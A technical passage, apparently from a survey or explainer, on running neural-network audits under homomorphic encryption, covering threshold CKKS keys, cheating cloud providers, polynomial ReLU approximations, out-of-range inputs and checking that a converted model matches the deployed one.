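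The difference probably has two causes. In a weighted sum, the computer can add up the three-part products first and relinearize only the total, so each product takes roughly three to four times as long as with unencrypted weights. Rotations, activation functions and bootstrapping also take about as long in either arrangement, and this network, whose activation function was a polynomial of degree 63, needed a lot of all three. The 8% may not apply to networks like those that Peng and colleagues compared, where operations with unencrypted weights took more than half of the running time. If those operations took three to four times as long, the whole run would take two to three times as long.

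Encrypted weights also take up far more space. In *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts* (2019), Chen, Dai and colleagues encrypted a digit classifier with about 55,000 weights. These would take up 0.22 megabytes in ordinary 32-bit form, but took up 18.5 megabytes when encrypted, about 84 times as much. The auditor has to store the encrypted weights and pay for the computation. The long-term risk is also reversed, because the auditor now holds an encrypted copy of the company's main asset, which a future attack on CKKS might decrypt.

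At the end of the run, the auditor has encrypted logits but no key, so the company must agree to decrypt them. If the company decrypts them directly, it learns how its model did on every item and can stop cooperating when the results look bad. Intoci and colleagues avoid this with a masked decryption. Suppose the company's key is 7, the modulus is 100,000,000, and the logit is 3, stored as 3,000. Leaving out the noise, the ciphertext might be $c_0$ = 13,583,254 and $c_1$ = 12,345,678. The auditor adds a random mask, 42,920,370, to $c_0$ and sends the result with $c_1$. The company adds 7 × 12,345,678, reduces the sum modulo 100,000,000, and returns 42,923,370, which looks random to it. The auditor subtracts the mask to recover 3,000.

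The mask hides the logits from the company. But the auditor also holds the model's weights, encrypted under the same key, so a dishonest auditor could mask the weights and send them in place of the logits. The company would then decrypt its own model without noticing. Unless it adds another check, the company must either see the results or decrypt something it cannot identify.

### Splitting the key

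When the test data are patients' records, neither the company nor the auditor should be able to decrypt them. The simplest solution is for the hospital to hold the only key. It encrypts the records, the company runs its model on them, and the hospital decrypts the logits and reports an error rate. But then the hospital sees all the logits, which the company may not want, and the auditor has to trust the hospital to report the error rate correctly.

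Alternatively, the parties can use a key that nobody holds alone. *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors* (Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of scheme. In threshold encryption, the parties fix a joint key before the computation and encrypt everything under it. In multi-key encryption, each party encrypts under its own key, and the result is encrypted under a combination of the keys involved.

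For threshold CKKS, the hospital, the company and the auditor each pick a secret share $s_i$. They all use the same public random polynomial $a$, and each publishes

$$b_i = -as_i + e_i \pmod q.$$

The sum of the three $b_i$ is an ordinary CKKS public key whose secret key is $s = s_1 + s_2 + s_3$. Nobody ever computes $s$. To decrypt $(c_0, c_1)$, each party contributes $c_1s_i$ plus some fresh noise, and

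$$c_0 + c_1s_1 + c_1s_2 + c_1s_3 = m + e \pmod q,$$

where $e$ collects all the noise.

The key 7 could be split into shares of 2 for the hospital, 4 for the auditor and 1 for the company. Multiplying each share by $c_1$ = 12,345,678 gives contributions of 24,691,356, 49,382,712 and 12,345,678. Adding these to the $c_0$ of the earlier example, 13,581,755, gives 100,001,501, which wraps around to 1,501, as before. Any two parties without the third would get a meaningless number. Without the fresh noise, anyone could divide a contribution by $c_1$ and find that party's share.

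A threshold ciphertext is still a pair, however many parties there are. A multi-key ciphertext grows. With $k$ parties it has $k+1$ parts and decrypts to

$$c_0 + c_1s_1 + \dots + c_ks_k.$$

Multiplying two of these produces terms such as $s_1s_2$, which mix the secrets of two parties, so neither party can make the evaluation key for them alone. Chen and colleagues solved this by combining one party's evaluation key with the other's public key. They measured how the work grows on a laptop, here with $N = 16{,}384$:

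| Parties | Multiply and relinearize (ms) | Rotate (ms) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 59 | 24 |
| 2 | 165 | 49 |
| 4 | 521 | 95 |
| 8 | 1,845 | 193 |

They also classified a handwritten digit with the image and the model encrypted under different keys. This took 1.8 seconds, and accuracy was 98.4%, the same as without encryption. Multi-key encryption makes sense when the participants are not known in advance, such as when more hospitals may join later. For a hospital, a company and an auditor who sign an agreement at the start, a threshold key is simpler and produces smaller ciphertexts.

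Intoci and colleagues used threshold CKKS in the set-up where they encrypted both the data and the model. The organisations that trained the model together each hold a share of the key, and the data stay secret as long as at least one of them refuses to take part in an improper decryption. An audit would need a different group of keyholders that includes the hospital, because the company could read the patients' records if it held all the shares.

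Encrypting both sides was faster than encrypting one. With three key holders, the 50-layer network took 2.09 seconds per image, about half the time of either other set-up. The key holders can together refresh a ciphertext that has run out of levels, using one round of messages. This replaces ordinary bootstrapping and uses up no levels, but everyone has to stay online during the run. Inference slows moderately as key holders are added. A batch on a 20-layer network took 246 seconds with three key holders and 354 seconds with twenty.

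If decryption requires every party's key share, any party, including a company that expects to do badly, can block the result by withholding its share. *An Efficient Threshold Access-Structure for RLWE-Based Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux, 2022) describes a version in which any $t$ of the $N$ parties can decrypt. With two out of three, the hospital and the auditor could decrypt the result without the company, but the company and the auditor could also decrypt the patients' records without the hospital. For medical data, the hospital's share would have to be compulsory.

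### Computing the score before opening anything

Sharing the key stops any one party from reading the logits, but the auditor still needs an error rate. The parties can compute it under encryption and decrypt only the total. Suppose that the hospital also encrypts two labels for each photograph: $y_i$, which is 1 if the biopsy found cancer, and $g_i$, which is 1 if the patient has dark skin. Let $d_i$ be the logit for "see a doctor" minus the logit for "harmless". The number of missed cancers among patients with dark skin is

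$$\sum_i g_i\,y_i\,(1 - h(d_i)),$$

where $h$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. With one photograph per slot, adding up 2,048 slots takes eleven rotations, by 1, 2, 4 and so on, each followed by an addition. The parties decrypt this total and the total number of such cancers, and do the division in the open.

$h$ is the difficult part because it is a comparison, which CKKS can only approximate with a polynomial. The approximation is worst when its input is near zero. If four cancers have $h$ values of 0.99, 0.98, 0.51 and 0, the encrypted count of missed cancers is 1.52, although the model missed only one. A few near-ties hardly matter among thousands of photographs, but they could matter in a small subgroup.

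Poupart proposed a scheme of this kind in a blog post, *FHE for Open Model Audits* (2024). An evaluator would publish an encrypted test set, so that anyone could watch a model being tested on it without learning the questions. For a company that doesn't want to reveal which items its model got wrong, Poupart adds a shared public key and a private key divided among the parties, who compute the accuracy under encryption and decrypt only that result. A regulator would own and certify the test data. Poupart based the proposal on TFHE, which can compare numbers exactly, but still called the scheme "not practicable" because it needs a separate scoring program for each dataset, a new key for each model, and a fresh encryption of the test set every time.

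The company will also want to know what the scoring program does before it helps decrypt the output. Bucknall and colleagues describe an earlier proposal in which the model owner views and approves all audit code. That would protect the company here but would also reveal the scoring rule to it.

Some scores need no comparison. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system for a responsible-AI team and a product owner. The team holds estimates of each person's race or ethnicity, and the owner holds the model's test values. If $p_i$ is the probability that person $i$ belongs to a group and $v_i$ is the test value, the group's average is

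$$\frac{\sum_i p_iv_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

The encrypted part needs only addition and multiplication by known numbers, so an additively homomorphic scheme is enough. The model itself runs unencrypted, so auditing it on users' data that the company already has takes far less computation. The audit relies on the company to report the test values honestly.

Other attempts have used homomorphic encryption for only part of the work, or not at all. OwnYourAI's summary of *PETA*, a framework for privacy-enabled testing of AI models, describes three tests. The first checks calibration, which means that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. PETA adjusts the model's confidence under homomorphic encryption, and the optimization took 242 seconds without bootstrapping. Skipping bootstrapping may require extra rounds in which the client re-encrypts values.

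PETA runs its other two tests with secure multi-party computation, which handles comparisons well. The parties exchange messages throughout the calculation, and each sees only scrambled pieces of the data. One test searches for small changes to an image that make the model fail. It took 2.5 hours on a VGG network, or 1.28 hours when the search changed only the important parts of the image. The fairness test took 285 minutes to prepare, with 1.94 gigabytes of communication per party, and another 39 minutes to compute the fairness measures.

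Multi-party computation has also worked on a real medical model. Stanford researchers had trained a network with 7 million parameters to find lung diseases in chest X-rays, and Microsoft's *EzPC* project tested it on 500 patient images from another institution. Neither side saw the other's data. The most similar method that uses homomorphic encryption is probably the hybrid in *MIOPE* (Maat, Davies and colleagues, 2025). A client sends encrypted queries to several models, and multi-party computation combines their answers so that the client sees only the combined prediction. *MIOPE* tested this on regression models, which are much simpler than a deep network.

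### What if somebody cheats?

Most of these systems assume that the parties are honest but curious, meaning that they follow the protocol correctly but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Under this assumption, a company would run the right network on the auditor's photographs, and the encryption only has to stop the company from reading them.

Jayashankar and colleagues explicitly treat the model's architecture as public. They don't try to hide the input size, the number of words a language model generates, or anything else that the pattern of computation reveals. They also exclude from their threat model attacks that copy a model through its outputs and servers that return wrong results.

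These exclusions are reasonable for a commercial prediction service, which would lose customers if it returned bad predictions. But an audited company may gain from returning wrong results, so the assumption is weaker in an audit, even though the audit depends on it.

A dishonest cloud provider can also expose the weights. Suppose the company and the auditor hire a provider to run the model, with the weights encrypted under the company's key and the photographs under the auditor's. Chen and colleagues argued that the provider could not learn one party's data even by colluding with the other, which is true as long as it computes what it was asked to. Sperling and Kulkarni, in *SONNI* (2025), point out that a dishonest provider could return something derived from the encrypted weights instead of the prediction. The company would help to decrypt it without knowing what it contained, and the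 auditor would receive part of the model. Multi-key encryption has the same weakness as masked decryption.

Their remedy is to reserve some slots for a check. The company fills these with random secret inputs whose correct answers it knows, and shuffles them among the auditor's data. The provider can't tell which slots are which, so if it replaces the results with weights, it will probably overwrite some check values too. The company helps decrypt the prediction only after the auditor has shown that the check values are correct. A further step lets the auditor show this without revealing the prediction.

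If $d$ slots hold data and $m$ hold checks, the chance of stealing $k$ weights unnoticed is at most about

$$\left(\frac{d}{d+m}\right)^k.$$

With 2 check slots out of 1,024, the chance of stealing all 32,768 weights of a small model one at a time is $1.51 \times 10^{-28}$. Small thefts are harder to prevent. Even with 32 check slots, an attacker who wants 10 weights succeeds 72% of the time, and reducing that chance to about 0.1% takes 512 slots, half the ciphertext. Sperling and Kulkarni calculated these probabilities and did not test the protocol on a deep network.

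The longer version of *SONNI* also acknowledges that a failed check doesn't show whether the provider or the client cheated. In an audit, the company does the checking, so it could claim that a check had failed, refuse to decrypt, and blame the auditor.

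## Converting a trained network and checking that it is still the same model

The company has to rewrite its network as additions, multiplications and rotations before running it under encryption. Most of the network converts exactly, but the activation functions don't, and how the company replaces them determines whether the auditor is still testing the model that customers use.

### Matrix products and convolutions

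A fully connected layer multiplies a vector by a table of weights. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built an open-source system for running the language model Llama 3 8B on encrypted text, describe a common method that works along the table's diagonals. Let $D_k(A)$ be the $k$-th diagonal of a $D \times D$ table $A$, wrapping around at the edge, and let $\rho^k(x)$ be the vector $x$ rotated by $k$ slots. Then

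$$Ax = \sum_{k=0}^{D-1} D_k(A) \odot \rho^k(x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies slot by slot. The first layer of the toy network has the rows (1, −3) and (0.5, 1), so its diagonals are (1, 1) and (−3, 0.5). The company multiplies the encrypted input (2, 1) by (1, 1) and the rotated copy (1, 2) by (−3, 0.5). This gives (2, 1) and (−3, 1), which add up to (−1, 2), the values of both units before ReLU. None of these multiplications depends on another, so the whole product uses one level, however large the table is.

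A table with 4,096 rows and columns, as in Llama 3 8B, would need 4,095 rotations this way. The company can reduce that to 126 by rotating the input by 1 to 63 slots, combining the copies into 64 partial sums, and rotating those sums by multiples of 64.

A convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers, slides a small grid of weights called a filter over the picture. Suppose a 3×3 picture fills slots 0 to 8, row by row, and the filter is 2×2. The output at slot 0 needs the pixels in slots 0, 1, 3 and 4. The company therefore makes three copies of the picture, rotated by 1, 3 and 4 slots, multiplies the original and each copy by the matching filter weight, and adds the results. Slots 0, 1, 3 and 4 then hold correct outputs. The other five hold meaningless values because the filter extends past the edge of the picture at those positions.

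Multiplying by a mask, a vector with 1 in the slots to keep and 0 in the others, clears the garbage but uses another level. *HEMET* (Lou and Jiang, 2021) avoids this by merging the mask with the coefficients of the steps that follow it. This changes the order of the arithmetic but not the function the network computes. *HEMET* also saves levels by changing the network's design. In SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, it replaces two of the four main modules with ordinary convolutions, which reduces the number of rescalings from fifteen to twelve. An auditor could accept the merging, but the redesigned network is a different model.

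### Packing photographs into slots

The layout of the data in the slots determines how many rotations the network needs. The table below compares three layouts for 32×32-pixel colour images, with $N = 8{,}192$ and therefore 4,096 slots.

| What one ciphertext holds | Ciphertexts for 1 picture | Ciphertexts for 2,000 pictures | Rotations in linear layers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| One colour value at one pixel, for every picture in the batch | 3,072 | 3,072 | None |
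| One colour channel of one picture | 3 | 6,000 | Within a channel |
| One whole picture | 1 | 2,000 | Within and across channels |

CryptoNets used the layout with one slot per picture. Each weight is then a single number that multiplies a whole ciphertext, and a layer's values can be rearranged just by relabelling ciphertexts. *FFConv* (2021) notes the drawback that a single picture needs as many ciphertexts as a full batch.

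An audit has many inputs and is not urgent, which favours giving each picture one slot in every ciphertext, but larger photographs make the upload very large. A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. With the 3.6-megabyte ciphertexts of Cheon and colleagues' example, which have 16,384 slots, the auditor would upload about 540 gigabytes for 2,000 mole photographs and leave most of the slots empty. Packing each photograph into ten ciphertexts would reduce the upload to 72 gigabytes.

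Each layer must also produce its output in the layout that the next layer needs, or the company must rearrange it, which takes time. The unencrypted weights need a matching layout too. When Fan and colleagues applied a layout designed for a smaller language model to Llama 3 8B, the weight multiplications in one layer took 41.37 seconds, including 30.33 seconds to arrange and encode the weights. Their new layout, which reuses encoded weights, reduced these times to 5.32 and 1.07 seconds.

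### Normalization, pooling and softmax

Many networks rescale their values between layers. Batch normalization, which is common in image classifiers, computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

with four constants that stay fixed after training. The company can multiply them into the weights of a neighbouring layer, so the step disappears at no cost and with no error.

Language models usually normalize with numbers that depend on the input. Llama's version divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. Squaring and averaging are easy, but the company must approximate the inverse square root with a polynomial. Fan and colleagues use polynomials with an average degree of more than 200 for this step.

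Pooling shrinks a picture by combining neighbouring values. Average pooling takes rotations, additions and one multiplication by a constant. Max-pooling is harder because it has to find the larger of two numbers, which it can do through the sign function, $\operatorname{sgn}$, which is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones:

$$\max(a,b) = \frac{(a+b)+(a-b)\operatorname{sgn}(a-b)}{2}.$$

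CKKS can only approximate the sign. To find the largest of four values, the company has to find the larger value in each of two pairs and then compare those two, which uses twice as many levels as a single comparison.

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. When it is the last step of a classifier, the company can leave it out and the auditor can apply it after decrypting the logits. A language model also uses it inside every layer, to decide how much weight each earlier word gets. Fan and colleagues use an algorithm by Cho and colleagues that relies on the identity

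$$\mathrm{softmax}(2x)_i = \frac{\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i^2}{\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}(x)_j^2}.$$

Squaring the outputs of a softmax and dividing them by the sum of the squares has the same effect as doubling its inputs. For example, the softmax of (1, 0) is (0.731, 0.269), and this step turns it into (0.881, 0.119), the softmax of (2, 0). The company can therefore shrink the scores until a polynomial approximates the exponential well, then repeat this step to undo the shrinking. Most layers of Llama 3 8B need two doublings, and the last needs five. The method also subtracts an upper limit from the scores first. Since the company can't look for the largest score while the scores are encrypted, it has to estimate this limit beforehand from other text.

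### Retraining with simple polynomials

Polynomials can in principle replace all of these functions. *Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and colleagues, 2014) proved that a polynomial can approximate any network with continuous activation functions as closely as desired, provided the inputs stay within a bounded region. The proof doesn't establish how large the polynomial has to be. If each layer has degree $d$, a network of $l$ layers has degree $d^l$, so twenty layers of degree 2 give a degree of about a million. The paper suggests training a shallow network to imitate the deep one, but this again replaces the model.

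Unless the auditor decrypts intermediate values and applies the real ReLU, the company can either retrain the network with a very simple polynomial in place of ReLU or approximate ReLU closely.

CryptoNets simply replaced the activation function with $x^2$, which uses one level. Trained this way, it recognized about 99% of handwritten digits. Accuracy fell on harder pictures, as in two early results that Boemer and colleagues cite on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The *CHET* compiler (Dathathri, Saarikivi and colleagues, 2018) used $ax^2 + bx$, and accuracy fell from 84% to 81.5%. The accuracy of a network by Hesamifard and colleagues fell from 94.2% to 91.5%.

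The encryption itself probably did not cause such losses. *EVA* (2019), which describes a later compiler, reports a negligible difference in accuracy between encrypted and unencrypted inference once a network has polynomial activations.

A trained network must be retrained if its ReLUs are replaced with a quadratic polynomial. Chou, Beal and colleagues (2018), in *Faster CryptoNets*, chose $x^2/8 + x/2 + 1/4$ because multiplying by coefficients that are powers of two takes less computation. This polynomial is close to ReLU at $x = 2$ (1.75 versus 2) but far from it at $x = -10$ (7.75 versus 0). When Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Precise Approximation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Homomorphically Encrypted Data*, tried this polynomial and $x^2$ in trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, accuracy dropped to about 10%, no better than guessing.

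Retraining can also fail. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023) describes training a three-layer network with a degree-4 polynomial that approximated ReLU between −5 and 5. One value in the first layer went too far outside that range, and two training steps later the weights were no longer valid numbers.

*Pacifo* (2026) still uses a simple polynomial, approximating ReLU on [−1, 1] with a quadratic whose maximum error is about 0.06. Its client computes most activations exactly on unencrypted data, so only a few need the quadratic. This arrangement wouldn't suit a company that wants to keep all of its weights.

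### Approximating ReLU closely

ReLU can be written with the sign function as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \frac{x + x\operatorname{sgn}(x)}{2},$$

so a good polynomial for the sign gives a good polynomial for ReLU. A single polynomial would need a very high degree. It is cheaper to apply several smaller ones in a row, each of which pushes its input closer to 1 or −1. The polynomial $(3x - x^3)/2$ is a simple example. Starting from 0.3 and applying it repeatedly gives 0.44, 0.61, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.996. Starting from −0.3 gives the same numbers with a minus sign.

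Lee and colleagues do this with polynomials fitted for the purpose. One of their versions applies polynomials of degree 15, 15 and 27 in turn, which use four, four and five levels. Multiplying the result by $x$ uses one more, for 14 in total. On the interval [−1, 1], the resulting ReLU is never off by more than $2^{-13}$, or about 0.00012. It takes 25 ciphertext multiplications, while they estimate that a single polynomial of the same accuracy would need degree 1,151 and 70 multiplications.

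Values inside a network are often larger than 1. If $r$ is the approximation on $[-1, 1]$, then $B\,r(x/B)$ works on $[-B, B]$, but its error is also $B$ times as large. For CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues chose $B = 50$ by adding a margin to the largest values that reached the activation functions. This raises the maximum error to 50 × 0.00012 ≈ 0.0061.

The two units in the toy network had the values −1 and 2, which ReLU turns into 0 and 2. With the approximation, each of these outputs could be off by up to 0.0061. The logit for "see a doctor" exceeds the logit for "harmless" by the sum of the two outputs, so this difference could be off by up to 0.0122. The difference was 2, so the approximation can't change the label. A photograph with a difference of 0.01 could get the other label.

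In a deeper network, each linear layer can magnify the errors from earlier layers, and each ReLU adds a new one. Lee and colleagues prove that the final error still shrinks in proportion to the error of a single ReLU. They then measure how good the approximation has to be in practice by running the polynomials in trained networks, without retraining, on unencrypted CIFAR-10 pictures. The last three columns show accuracy.

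| Levels per ReLU | Maximum error on [−50, 50] | ResNet-20 | ResNet-110 | VGG-16 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 11 | 0.049 | 19.96% | 67.02% | 32.93% |
| 12 | 0.024 | 80.91% | 86.75% | 78.27% |
| 13 | 0.012 | 86.44% | 89.17% | 89.69% |
| 14 | 0.006 | 88.01% | 89.62% | 91.13% |
| 15 | 0.003 | 88.41% | 89.84% | 91.87% |
| Original ReLU | 0 | 88.36% | 89.87% | 91.99% |

The results change sharply between 11 and 12 levels. An error of 0.049 ruins ResNet-20, even though it is small relative to values of up to 50. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, ResNet-152 scored 77.52% with the approximation and 78.31% without it, at $B = 400$.

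*Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Deep Neural Network* (2021) used polynomials of the same three degrees to run ResNet-20 under CKKS. The network applies ReLU 19 times in sequence. These activations alone would take 266 levels, so the network has to bootstrap repeatedly.

Smooth activation functions are easier to approximate because they don't have ReLU's sharp corner. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) compared two small digit classifiers whose activation functions were replaced with polynomials of degree 119. The guaranteed limit on the output error was 0.0003 for the network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and 2.93 for the network with ReLU. An auditor can't choose the activation function, but should expect a model that already has a smooth one to be easier to convert.

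### Why an audit needs the original model

Audit findings apply to one particular model. A network retrained for encryption has different weights and makes different mistakes, so findings about it may not apply to the original, even if the two are about equally accurate. Customers of a prediction service have little reason to complain about such a change, since they want good predictions.

Suppose the deployed mole classifier misses 4 in 100 cancers on light skin and 12 in 100 on dark skin. The company retrains it with $x^2$ as the activation function, and the new network misses 8 in 100 in both groups. If both groups have the same number of cancers, the overall miss rate is still 8 in 100. But an auditor who tests the new network won't find the difference between groups that they were looking for, even though the deployed classifier still has it.

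Retraining could also improve the audited version, whether or not the company intends it to. An audit should therefore require a model-preserving conversion, which keeps the trained network and only approximates its functions. This rules out much of the earlier work. Lee and colleagues noted in 2021 that most previous studies had relied on low-degree polynomials, which often meant designing and training a new network. The requirement does not apply if customers use the converted network, for example because the company sells encrypted predictions, since that network is then the right one to audit.

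Retraining is a constant temptation because it can recover accuracy lost by using a ReLU approximation that needs less computation. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, ResNet-20 scored 10% with an approximation that used seven levels per ReLU, half as many as the accurate one. Ten more rounds of training raised the score to 80.28%.

Some changes to the weights leave the model's function unchanged. Merging batch normalization into a layer is one example, and so are the rotations that Fan and colleagues build into Llama's weights to spread out unusually large values. They also describe earlier work that puts a fixed prefix before every input to keep later values smaller. The prefix changes the model's input, so an auditor should treat it as a change to the model unless the deployed product uses it too.

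Even a close approximation differs from the original, and its accuracy may not show the difference. In the ImageNet experiment, GoogLeNet's accuracy rose from 68.13% to 69.76%. That is good for a customer, but it means at least 815 of the 50,000 pictures got a different label.

### Inputs outside the expected range

Like the formula for $1/x$, all of these approximations are accurate only on a chosen interval and fail badly outside it. Repeatedly applying the polynomial $(3x - x^3)/2$ turns 0.3 into nearly 1 after five rounds, but it turns 3 into −9, then 351, then about −21.6 million. The value soon becomes too large for the ciphertext's modulus, and the message is lost.

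The auditor finds out only after decryption that a value fell outside the interval. *A Simple Solution for Homomorphic Evaluation on Large Intervals* (2024) warns that a single such value contaminates the whole computation. CKKS stores all the slots together in the coefficients of one polynomial, so a wrap-around in the coefficients can corrupt every slot. If each of the 2,000 photographs has its own slot, one strange photograph could therefore spoil the results for the other 1,999.

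Developers usually choose the intervals by running the network on ordinary data and adding a margin. Fan and colleagues widen the observed range by a factor of 1.2 and acknowledge that values may still fall outside it. They found similar ranges for two large collections of ordinary English text, but this doesn't show that unusual text would produce values in the same ranges.

To test the effect of a change in data, Kern and colleagues set the intervals for a digit classifier with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and then gave it digits from USPS, another standard set. Of the unaltered USPS pictures, 5.18% produced values outside the intervals. This rose to 12.3% when the researchers searched for harmful combinations of small rotations, shifts and noise. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, no unaltered pictures from a new test set produced values outside the intervals, but the search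 succeeded for 46.7% of them. The altered pictures still looked realistic. The team ran a sample of the MNIST cases under CKKS, and every one produced an arithmetic error.

These networks were small, and the higher rates come from a deliberate search, so the rates don't show how often a mole classifier would fail. But auditors often choose inputs because they are unusual, such as blurred photographs or pictures from a different camera, so an audit would probably produce values outside the intervals more often than ordinary use does. Worse, if the company's data contained few patients with dark skin, the intervals might fit them poorly, and the failures would be concentrated in the group that the audit is about.

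Wider intervals help, but going from $B = 50$ to $B = 400$ makes the error eight times as large, and Lee and colleagues' construction needs about three more levels per ReLU to compensate. The auditor could also ask the company to set the intervals with more varied data. Asking for blurred photographs of dark skin would reveal something about the test, so it would be safer to ask for a broad public collection with many kinds of distortion.

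Kern and colleagues offer a more rigorous solution. They use verification software to calculate limits that no permitted input can exceed, and fit the polynomials to those limits. This eliminated the failures. Accuracy stayed almost the same in the smaller CIFAR-10 classifier and fell from 77.28% to 75.13% in the larger one. However, they trained their networks in a way that keeps the limits tight, which an audited company may not have done. They also expect the limits to be too loose for deeper networks, including modern image classifiers.

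### Conversion with Google's HEIR compiler

Doing all this by hand takes a team of cryptographers. Kun (2026), in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, presents HEIR, an open-source compiler that converts trained models to run on encrypted inputs. In a companion article, Kun (2026) describes how the conversion works. For the mole classifier it would go roughly like this:

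1. The company exports the trained model from PyTorch, a common framework for building networks, to MLIR, a format in which HEIR represents programs.
2. It marks which inputs are secret. Here that is the photograph. The weights stay unencrypted.
3. It writes down the range of values that can reach each activation function. HEIR relies on these ranges when it replaces the functions with polynomials.
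4. It chooses the encryption library, the number of slots, the level budget and the scale. HEIR then generates the program.
5. It runs the program in debugging mode, which decrypts intermediate results and compares them with the ordinary model.

Exporting and marking are not yet automatic. Kun is working on a feature that would estimate the ranges from a validation set, which would save labour but would not solve the problem of unusual inputs. HEIR also doesn't support every PyTorch operation yet.

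One of the examples is a credit card fraud detector with three linear layers and a smooth activation function, the sigmoid. The encrypted version lost about two bits of precision compared with the ordinary model, which makes the uncertainty in a number about four times as large. For the transaction that Kun shows, the decrypted logits were 16.46 for "legitimate" and −16.78 for "fraud", so an error of this size couldn't have changed the answer. A larger scale would reduce the loss of precision but slow the program down, and Kun notes that balancing the two takes expertise in homomorphic encryption.

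Debugging requires the secret key, so in an audit the company should debug with its own key and public photographs. It must never use the auditor's key, and the auditor shouldn't see the intermediate values, because they reveal information about the weights.

### Comparing the two versions

The auditor can test the conversion before using any secret photographs. The error has two sources, which Kern and colleagues write as

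$$f_{\mathrm{CKKS}}(x) = f(x) + e_\pi(x) + e_{\mathrm{CKKS}}(x).$$

Here $f$ is the original network, $e_\pi$ is the error from the polynomials and $e_{\mathrm{CKKS}}$ is the error from the encryption. In the GELU digit classifier, the encryption error was about $10^{-7}$, far below the guaranteed limit of 0.0003 on the polynomial error. The company can test the polynomials without encryption, so it can check most of the error quickly on many thousands of inputs and save the encrypted runs for a smaller sample.

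Fan and colleagues plan such a comparison for Llama 3 8B. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 12.67 for the original model and 12.79 for the version with polynomials. The paper leaves the figure for the encrypted model blank, and reports only that three encrypted runs on a single prompt all produced the expected next word fragment. Perplexity is also an average over ordinary text, so it could miss a change in the rare responses that a safety audit looks for.

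For the mole classifier, the auditor and the company could proceed as follows.

1. They choose public photographs that include both ordinary and unusual cases, with enough from every group that the audit will compare. They also agree in advance how much difference is acceptable.

2. The company runs the original network, the polynomial version and the encrypted version on the same photographs. During the polynomial run, it counts how often a value leaves its interval. Where possible, the auditor also sends the photographs to the public product, to check that the "original" gives the same answers as the one on sale.

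3. They compare the logits. The most useful number is the margin, the logit for "see a doctor" minus the logit for "harmless", because its sign determines the label. They record the largest change in the margin as well as the average, separately for each group.

4. They count label changes in both directions. If 7 of 1,000 photographs change from "harmless" to "see a doctor" and another 7 change the other way, both versions refer the same number of patients. Accuracy may not change either. But 14 patients got a different answer, and if most of the newly missed cancers are on dark skin, the conversion has altered the finding.

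5. After the secret test, the auditor counts the photographs whose margins are so close to zero that an error of the size seen in step 3 could have changed the label. Suppose that the encrypted run misses 30 of 300 cancers on dark skin, and that 2 of the 30 are this close. So are 3 of the cancers it caught. If the errors are no larger than they were on the public photographs, the original network misses between 28 and 33, or 9.3% to 11%. A miss rate of 4% on light skin would still be clearly lower, but one of 10% would leave the comparison undecided.

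If none of 1,000 public photographs changes its label, the true rate of changes could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 6 of the 2,000 secret photographs would change label, assuming they resemble the public ones.

Some photographs with values outside the intervals will produce absurd logits. The auditor can recognize these photographs and run them again in separate ciphertexts. If a photograph fails again, the auditor should report it as having no result rather than count it as a mistake by the model. The report should give the number of failures in each group, since leaving out the most unusual photographs could make the model look better than it is. A value only slightly outside its interval is more troublesome, because it might produce a wrong logit that looks normal.

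The two versions of a language model should be compared on the same fixed text, using their logits for each next word. If each version generates its own text instead, one changed word makes the text after it differ too, and the auditor can no longer tell how much of the difference came from the conversion.

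## The MobileNetV2 experiment and what it would mean for an audit

The polynomials that replace activation functions cause most of the error in an encrypted network, and they fail on inputs outside the intervals they were designed for. The company can avoid them by sending encrypted values to the auditor, who decrypts them, applies the real activation function and encrypts the results again. This is called client-aided inference. In 2019, Boemer and colleagues used it in Intel's nGraph-HE2 to run MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on encrypted pictures from ImageNet. To their knowledge, nobody had evaluated an ImageNet network homomorphically before.

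Later systems run networks of this size without decrypting anything along the way. The experiment still closely resembles an audit, because it tested an ordinary trained network, unchanged, on thousands of pictures at once.

### How the experiment worked

After each activation function, the client sends back ciphertexts with all their levels restored. CKKS therefore only has to support the multiplications between one activation function and the next, however deep the network is. For MobileNetV2, $N = 4{,}096$ and three primes in the modulus were enough. *MP2ML* (Boemer, Cammarota and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to nGraph-HE2, estimates that without this step the network would need $N = 32{,}768$ and 24 primes. Each ciphertext would then take up 12.58 megabytes instead of 0.26.

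The researchers doubled the maximum batch size from 2,048 pictures to 4,096 by fitting two pictures into each slot instead of one, a method they call complex packing. A CKKS slot can hold a complex number $a + bi$, but a neural network uses only real numbers, so the imaginary part is normally unused. If a pixel has the value 2 in one picture and 5 in the other, the client stores both as $2 + 5i$. Multiplying by a weight of 0.5 gives $1 + 2.5i$, which is correct for both pictures. Addition also keeps the two pictures' values separate.

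Multiplying two such numbers mixes up the pictures. The square of $2 + 5i$ is $-21 + 20i$, not $4 + 25i$, so complex packing doesn't work with $x^2$ as the activation function. It works in client-aided inference, where the client applies ReLU to the real and imaginary parts separately after decrypting them. On CryptoNets with ReLU, complex packing reduced the amortized time on one processor thread from 2.72 to 1.44 milliseconds per picture.

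The framework also used lazy rescaling, which means rescaling only the total of a weighted sum. In client-aided inference, the server can skip the last rescaling before the client decrypts a ciphertext, because the client can account for the larger scale when reading the numbers.

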